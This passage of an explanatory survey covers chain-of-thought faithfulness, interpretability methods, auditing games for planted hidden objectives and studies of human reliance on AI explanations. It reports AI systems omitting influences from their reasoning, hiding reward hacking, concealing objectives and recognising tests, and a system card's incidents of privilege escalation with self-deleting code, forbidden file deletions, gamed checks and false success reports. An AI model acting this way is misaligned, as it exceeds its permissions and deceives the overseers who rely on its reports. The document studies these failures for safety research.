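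All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The wording was identical in both places, so it cannot account for the gap. The models also understood the cues, since each of the 11 that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

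In some cases where a model did not mention the cue, it may have had no influence to report. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which a model took a firm position without any cue, but a model could still have leaned towards the user's side on its own.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. All these tests compare one piece of a model's output with another, so they can expose an omission but cannot show that the rest of the reasoning matches the model's computation.

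An incomplete chain of thought is good enough for some purposes, because it can still contain the one sentence that reveals a problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, and that asking follow-up questions helps. Developers can sometimes match a larger model's ability with a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor, but the extra reasoning takes more computing power.

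### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

Training a model to write reasoning that looks honest can hide bad behaviour without stopping it, because the reward depends on the text, and a model can change the text without changing what it does. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for copying from an answer key left in its files, and 0.6 on average for solving the problem. If a grader deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the key, copying openly gets 0.5, which is less than solving the problem, but copying without mentioning the key still gets 1. Training favours the behaviour with the highest reward, so the model can keep copying and learn to leave the key out of its reasoning.

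Penalties of this kind can also affect what a model tells people who ask. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. They also penalised it for referring to the biases it was exploiting, and it then kept its motives secret when asked.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Developers can break such a rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of training runs for recent models in which graders had scored the chain of thought. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability.

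Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure on that reasoning but does not make it faithful. Chen and colleagues' under-2-per-cent result came from training that rewarded outcomes. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, although an overall result can hide a decline on tasks that a model can do with little written reasoning. OpenAI has since released much of its test suite and added results to its published reports on models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so outsiders can follow the trend. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in some conditions.

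### Reading features from a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain a neural network's internal computation in terms of its parts and their causal effects. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers rarely have a single meaning. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

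Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations, which are particular combinations of many numbers. They find them by training an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. In its standard form, it converts an activation vector x into a much longer list f, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b terms and leaves the language model unchanged. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active entries, with λ setting how strongly. Each token therefore gets a list with only a few non-zero entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a feature.

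Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active, and give it a name such as "Texas" or "rhymes with *it*". The label is their interpretation, so like any other explanation, it can be plausible but wrong.

### From features to attribution graphs

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a related network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to trace these steps. It doesn't rebuild the same activations but predicts the outputs of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process information at a single token position. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the predicted outputs of later layers. A signal that persists through ten layers can then appear as one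 feature instead of ten near-copies.

Substituting the transcoder for the perceptrons gives a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original. Lindsey and colleagues built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add error terms to correct for what the features miss. They then draw an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are active features, and its edges show how strongly each feature affects other features and the output. They remove the minor nodes and group related features by hand.

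For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the right output by a different route than the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Their method guarantees that some internal effects will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

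The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In one medical example, Claude suggested asking a patient with signs of heart failure about chest pain. The question helps to separate two possible diagnoses, but the graph did not show whether the model had weighed them against each other.

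### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can use attribution graphs to compare a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The graph contained no such procedure. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. In parallel, another set worked out the last digit. In that set, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combined to give 95.

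Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but it is unfaithful because Claude used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to produce correct answers, and nothing required its explanation to match the method it used.

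The graph also led the researchers to a discovery they would not have made from Claude's account. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in journal citations, where the model was predicting the year of publication from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

In another example, Claude started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate result that would lead to it, but its written reasoning presented the steps in the usual order. The hint test can show that such reasoning omits something, while the graph shows what the model did instead.

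### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

If a model's account of itself can be wrong, it would help to know which parts of its computation it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

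J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. W_U is the model's table for converting final activations into scores for words, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

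When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without writing "spider", yet "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

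These reportable representations, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, make up only a small part of what is in the model. They never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and few sparse autoencoder features align with them. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain, and they influence what the model reports far more than their size suggests. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

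A model can use information in ways that its reports do not reflect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when they asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage.

The same research gives a reason to take chains of thought seriously. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model could still classify text but failed almost all two-step questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. Written reasoning is more likely to be part of the real computation when a task is too hard for the model to do without it.

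In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Anthropic both developed the method and tested it on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article on its model-sharing platform, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on independent checking.

### Explanation as a conversation

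Attribution graphs and lens readings suit specialists. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should do more of the explaining. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand how it works over many turns of conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations accordingly.

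Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. A chess model could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and then set puzzles that introduce a strategy no human has used. A model with access to a project's code, experiments and past failures could show the developers patterns they had missed. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary, because it otherwise leaves nothing that other people can easily examine.

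Fitting an explanation to the listener makes it easier to follow and more convincing, but not more faithful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models do not know why they behave as they do. A model that handles long documents badly, for instance, may not know to mention it. They also warn that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. This happened in experiments by Gema and colleagues, where models often fitted their answers to a user's preferences without recording that they had done so. A model that tailors its explanations would have to adapt to its user all the time.

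Kim and colleagues propose that, after the conversation, the listener predict how the model will respond to new inputs. The researchers then compare these predictions with the model's actual responses. This is a better test than asking whether the listener found the explanation satisfying, but it can still miss an unfaithful explanation. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. To expose the error, the test would have to include cases where the method Claude describes and the one it uses lead to different results, such as the journal citations or an intervention on the feature for 6 plus 9.

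Kim and colleagues also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internals and compare its answers with the measured effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence the researchers can check. For high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for deception, however, they think inspecting the internals may be a better fit than conversation, because conversation depends on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviour.

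## Using explanations to find and correct faults in a model

Like the pneumonia model, an image classifier can fit its data well for the wrong reasons. A saliency map may expose this in one image. But a developer cannot study the maps for a whole dataset, and a handful picked by eye may not be typical.

### Comparing attributions with what people consider relevant

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, turned this inspection into a score that a computer can calculate for any number of images. The three MIT researchers need two sets of pixels for each image. H contains the pixels that a person would consider relevant. They usually take it from existing annotations, such as the boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. S contains the pixels that a saliency method ranks as most important to the model. They calculate two measures and average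 each over the dataset:

overlap = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

hit = 1 if the single most important pixel is in H, and 0 if it is not

The overlap is the area the two sets share, divided by the area they cover together. A model that recognises dogs by their ears gets a low overlap because H covers the whole dog, but it still scores a hit.

In their first experiment, Bang and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault by adding a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images where the colour was random.

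| Trained on | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Hits on the digit | Hits on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |

If all the available images had matching colours, a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the faulty model. The hit rate on the digit, measured on those same images, reveals the fault.

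The second experiment used photographs of faces from a collection in which people with black hair smile more often than people with blond hair. Bang and colleagues exaggerated this bias to 100 to 1 in the training data. The resulting smile detector was right 93.6 per cent of the time on test photographs with a similar bias, but its most important pixel was never in the mouth. On balanced photographs, its accuracy fell to 66.2 per cent.

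Somebody has to specify where a sound model would find its evidence, even though the developer does not have to suspect hair in advance. That can be hard even for smiles. A detector trained on balanced photographs scored a hit on the mouth only 26.3 per cent of the time, and Bang and colleagues point out that people also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes. They trained three more detectors on balanced data, all 92 to 93 per cent accurate. Their hit rates on the mouth were 84, 39 and 0.2 per cent, and the third detector mostly used the nose. A score based on the mouth alone would make that detector look as faulty as the one that used hair.

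Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet models. The average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the saliency method. Models that process an image in patches scored lower than others, partly because their gradients form blocky maps. A developer can therefore use the scores to compare similar models but not to set a general pass mark. Some accurate models scored lower than inaccurate ones. A model can also use the right object in the wrong way, for example by recognising apples only by their red colour. High scores did not predict how well models would adapt to a second, simpler set of images.

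### Penalising the wrong reasons during training

Once developers know that a model relies on the wrong inputs, they can discourage this when they retrain it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did so by changing the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −Σ yₙₖ·log ŷₙₖ + λ₁·Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂·Σ θᵢ²

The first term concerns right answers, and it grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. For the nth example, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k.

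The second term concerns right reasons. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked input d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise, so unmarked inputs add nothing to the term. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input would alter the sum of the log probabilities over all classes. Squaring it penalises both positive and negative slopes.

The third term is standard and keeps the model's parameters θ small. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

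Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network was 99.6 per cent accurate on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images. With the patches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

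People do not have to mark every example. On a set of tiny coloured images, marking about 1,000, or 5 per cent, was enough to make the network switch to a different rule. Fifty were enough when every batch of training data included some of them. Choosing λ₁ is harder, because the held-out data that developers normally use to tune such a weight may contain the same misleading patch. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much higher, the network does no better than guessing.

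A corrected explanation does not prove that the model is correct, because a gradient describes the model only near each example. The training images contained just ten shades of grey, one for each digit. A network's output could stay flat around each of these shades and jump between them. The gradient for the patch would then be zero in every training image, and so would the penalty, but the network would still use the shade to identify the digit. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without removing the shortcut. Penalising a language model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

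Ross and colleagues' network had stopped using the shortcut, and the evidence is its accuracy on images with random shades. A developer could make such images only after learning about the patch. A model can also get the same information from unmarked inputs, as the pneumonia model could have from inhaler prescriptions.

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the inputs with the steepest slopes as irrelevant, train another model, and repeat. The resulting models work for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second model matched the accuracy of the network trained without patches, although some later models used the patch again.

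Both versions of the method work best when people can interpret each input. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to mark single pixels or the numbers that represent a word. Marking inputs is even harder for a language model, because a word that is irrelevant to one prompt may be essential to the next. Developers of language models therefore usually have to investigate what a model has learned before deciding what to change.

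### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a language model, and other people who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the planted objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the developers wanted. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents that described this behaviour, then trained it to conceal its objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

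Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to describe the same exercise in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its replies may reveal it there.

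One game with four teams cannot show which tools work best, and the auditors cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audit them. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

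| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

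Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

The three best tools work with text alone. Tools that read or alter activations helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points for models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

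Sparse autoencoder features helped the auditor in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The auditor found this in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight when it had the features, which pointed it towards AI governance. With two of the text-based tools, it found the scepticism in 15 runs each. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. Features about the format of programming problems were active, which was relevant, but the auditor still had to guess what kind of fault they indicated. It kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

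This benchmark measures how much a tool helps a particular auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may make better use of the same tools. It also covers only faults that researchers planted with a small amount of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. Text-based methods can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

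Developers can also compare a model with the version they started from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways to do this for a model that has had extra training. One tries to identify the main direction in which the training changed the weights. The other uses only the two models' outputs and amplifies the differences between them.

### Internal readings in a system card

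System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests, provide evidence about faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes an unusually long study of the model's internals. The study used sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer, a tool that produces short plain-English descriptions of activations. Like feature labels, these descriptions can be wrong.

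The readings most affected how Anthropic interpreted its own safety tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. In simulated conversations that did not mention testing, Anthropic found signs that the model had identified the situation as a test in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns. In most of these turns, the model's text did not mention a test, so a reader of the transcripts would have missed the signs. In 465 transcripts of real work inside the company, the verbalizer's readings showed such signs in only about 0.3 per cent of turns.

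Anthropic then steered an early version of the model away from representations of being tested. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly through helping users with harmful requests. Steering in unrelated directions had smaller or insignificant effects. The ordinary tests had therefore made this version look somewhat safer than it was, although even when steered it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The readings were not very precise. A simpler detector, built from the average difference between prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that did not, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

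The readings also helped Anthropic judge what the model was trying to do in particular incidents. In one, an earlier version lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. That reason is credible, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the deletion, and the verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic classed the incident as a cover-up. The text alone also gave grounds for suspicion, because the model had called its own approach "sneaky".

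In a second incident, the text alone revealed the misconduct. The model came across an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and wrote that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence suggests that the model found the answer by accident, because no worrying features were active when it ran the search that exposed it.

Simple checks would also have caught two other cases. In one, the instructions ruled out macros, but the model wrote a script that used them and began with the line "No_macro_used=True". In the other, it deleted a test file it was not allowed to modify and then reported success. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, which its text never mentioned. Anthropic did not test whether this affected the model's actions. In the deletion case, the sparse autoencoders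 showed no sign of a grader, which Anthropic suspects was a limitation of the autoencoders.

A correctly labelled feature can also mislead a developer about what to change. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active when the model was searching for login details it wasn't authorised to use. Anthropic expected that amplifying such features would increase this behaviour, but strong amplification reduced it because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the idea of the act and disapproval of it.

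Another set of experiments indicated more clearly what to change. An earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards calm and relaxed states made these actions more frequent, while steering it towards caution or perfectionism made them rarer. The main difference was whether the model stopped to think before acting.

Anthropic also tried to identify which parts of training had caused the misbehaviour. Individual features often changed their effects during training, so it was difficult to attribute changes in behaviour to them. But in some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases and commands found material that had reinforced very similar behaviour. From such a search, a developer also learns which data to change.

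### The dispute over interpretability's role

Amodei argues that alignment will require a much better understanding of what happens inside models. Testing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to detect deception, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He also argues that developers now find ways to trick a model into harmful answers only by trial and error, and that seeing inside the model might let them block all such tricks systematically. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably detect a wide range of faults. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

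Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, want developers to design models to be interpretable from the start. They argue that training on human feedback changes a model's outputs but can leave the reasoning behind them unchanged, so a model may behave acceptably for unsafe reasons. Explanation methods such as SHAP do not solve this, because developers can manipulate them to hide, for example, a model's use of race. Experiments on a model's internals can show which components cause a behaviour, and developers can then alter those components without retraining the whole model.

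Sengupta and colleagues also list serious obstacles. Researchers may see the patterns they expect to see, and the work does not yet scale to the largest models. Their case for detecting deception rests largely on what the methods could do in principle. The Mythos Preview experiments support part of that case, since steering changed behaviour, but they also show that the effect of altering one component can be hard to predict.

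Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone will achieve the full picture that Amodei hopes for. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. A forum post about the interview, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying that models are too complex and messy for researchers to give robust guarantees. This matters most for deception, because researchers can show that a model is deceptive by finding one clear case, but to show that it is not, they would have to rule out deception in every part of the computation, including the parts they cannot yet read. Those parts may be large, since Amodei's essay reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while even a small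 one may contain a billion or more concepts.

Amodei replies that interpretability can be useful without being complete. Each advance helps developers diagnose more problems, and he expects them to use interpretability alongside other methods. Nanda also thinks partial understanding is useful for safety. They disagree mainly about how far that understanding can go, and therefore about how researchers should spend their time.

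Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team now chooses specific safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real problem. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering or reading the chain of thought, and develops more complex ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's earlier work on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods for dealing with the model's awareness of being tested.

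A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have had even less chance if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Google DeepMind's approach allows some curiosity-driven projects but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to check the results. That protects researchers from spending years on an attractive idea that produces nothing useful, though it could also end a project whose value takes longer to appear.

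The results so far favour the pragmatic approach for everyday work. Text-based tools performed best in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, and a text search traced some of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour to its training data. But most of the model's awareness of being tested did not appear in its text, so Anthropic had to use internal readings to find it. Some simple methods work on the internals, so a developer can follow Google DeepMind's advice and still look inside the model.

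### Deciding what counts as a fault

An explanation can reveal that a model has the wrong objective, but people still have to decide which objective is right. In the methods for image models, they do this by outlining the mouth or marking a patch as irrelevant. When Ross and colleagues' procedure produces several accurate models that work for different reasons, an expert has to choose one.

The judgement is harder when people disagree about values. One of the hidden behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark is a strong concern for animal welfare that makes the model withhold information from users who might harm animals. A cattle farmer might call this a fault, while an animal-rights campaigner might want every model to behave this way, and both could accept the same account of how the model works. Amodei compares a brain scan of a model to an MRI that doctors use to diagnose disease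 and check whether treatment is working. Doctors largely agree on what a healthy body is, but this model's developer would have to decide whose view of animals the model should follow before calling the behaviour a fault.

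## What explanations do to people's trust and decisions

A developer who learns that a model is faulty can change it, but a user can usually only follow the system's advice or reject it. An explanation helps if the user rejects more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people follow the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

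### Measuring reliance separately from trust

A questionnaire can show whether people trust a system, but not whether they rely on it at the right times. To measure reliance, researchers compare the decisions people make alone, with the AI's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. The difference between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject.

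In this invented example, people make 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct overall | 75 | 82 | 82 |
| Same decision as the AI | 69 | 82 | 90 |

The explanation raises agreement with the AI from 82 decisions to 90, but accuracy stays at 82 because people accept four more right suggestions and four more wrong ones. Overreliance rises from 50 to 70 per cent. A researcher who measured only agreement would miss this and might conclude that the explanation had created useful trust.

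The outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, but the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, the explanation raises accuracy from 86 to 88.5 per cent. If the AI is right in only 60 cases, the explanation lowers accuracy from 74 to 69 per cent. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, will therefore look helpful in any experiment with a sufficiently accurate AI.

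These measures judge each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this from judging the person's strategy. Someone who cannot check an answer, and knows the system is usually better at the task, may be sensible to follow it every time, even though this means following all of its mistakes.

### Experiments with earlier AI systems

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI was much better than people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so leaving the people out would have given the best results.

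Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening, about 100 completed each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from a classifier that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65 per cent of the time.

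One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and some also supported its second choice. An "adaptive" version supported the second choice only when the AI was unsure.

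On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer gave 88 per cent. Adding any kind of explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, as in the invented table. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less from seeing such clear errors.

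Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gap was wider on the other two tasks.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people would use explanations better if the system first made them think. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and explained each suggested replacement in terms of flavour and the carbohydrates the swap would cut.

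In two versions, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In three others, participants had to ask for the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
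| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate advice and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so losses when the AI was right probably offset most of the gains when it was wrong. Every version with advice also included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations and how much from the advice.

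Participants also rated how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it when it chose the wrong ingredient, but no more likely to follow it when it chose the right one. Participants who liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that caused the most overreliance.

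### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The number 370 counts results, not studies, because one experiment can produce several. To put different tasks on a common scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

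g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). By convention, an effect size (g) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Compared with the better of people or AI working alone, people working with AI scored an average of −0.25 when the AI gave explanations (142 effect sizes) and −0.21 when it did not (228). Compared with people working alone, they scored 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The results also varied widely, so explanations could help in some settings and harm in others even though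 the average difference was small.

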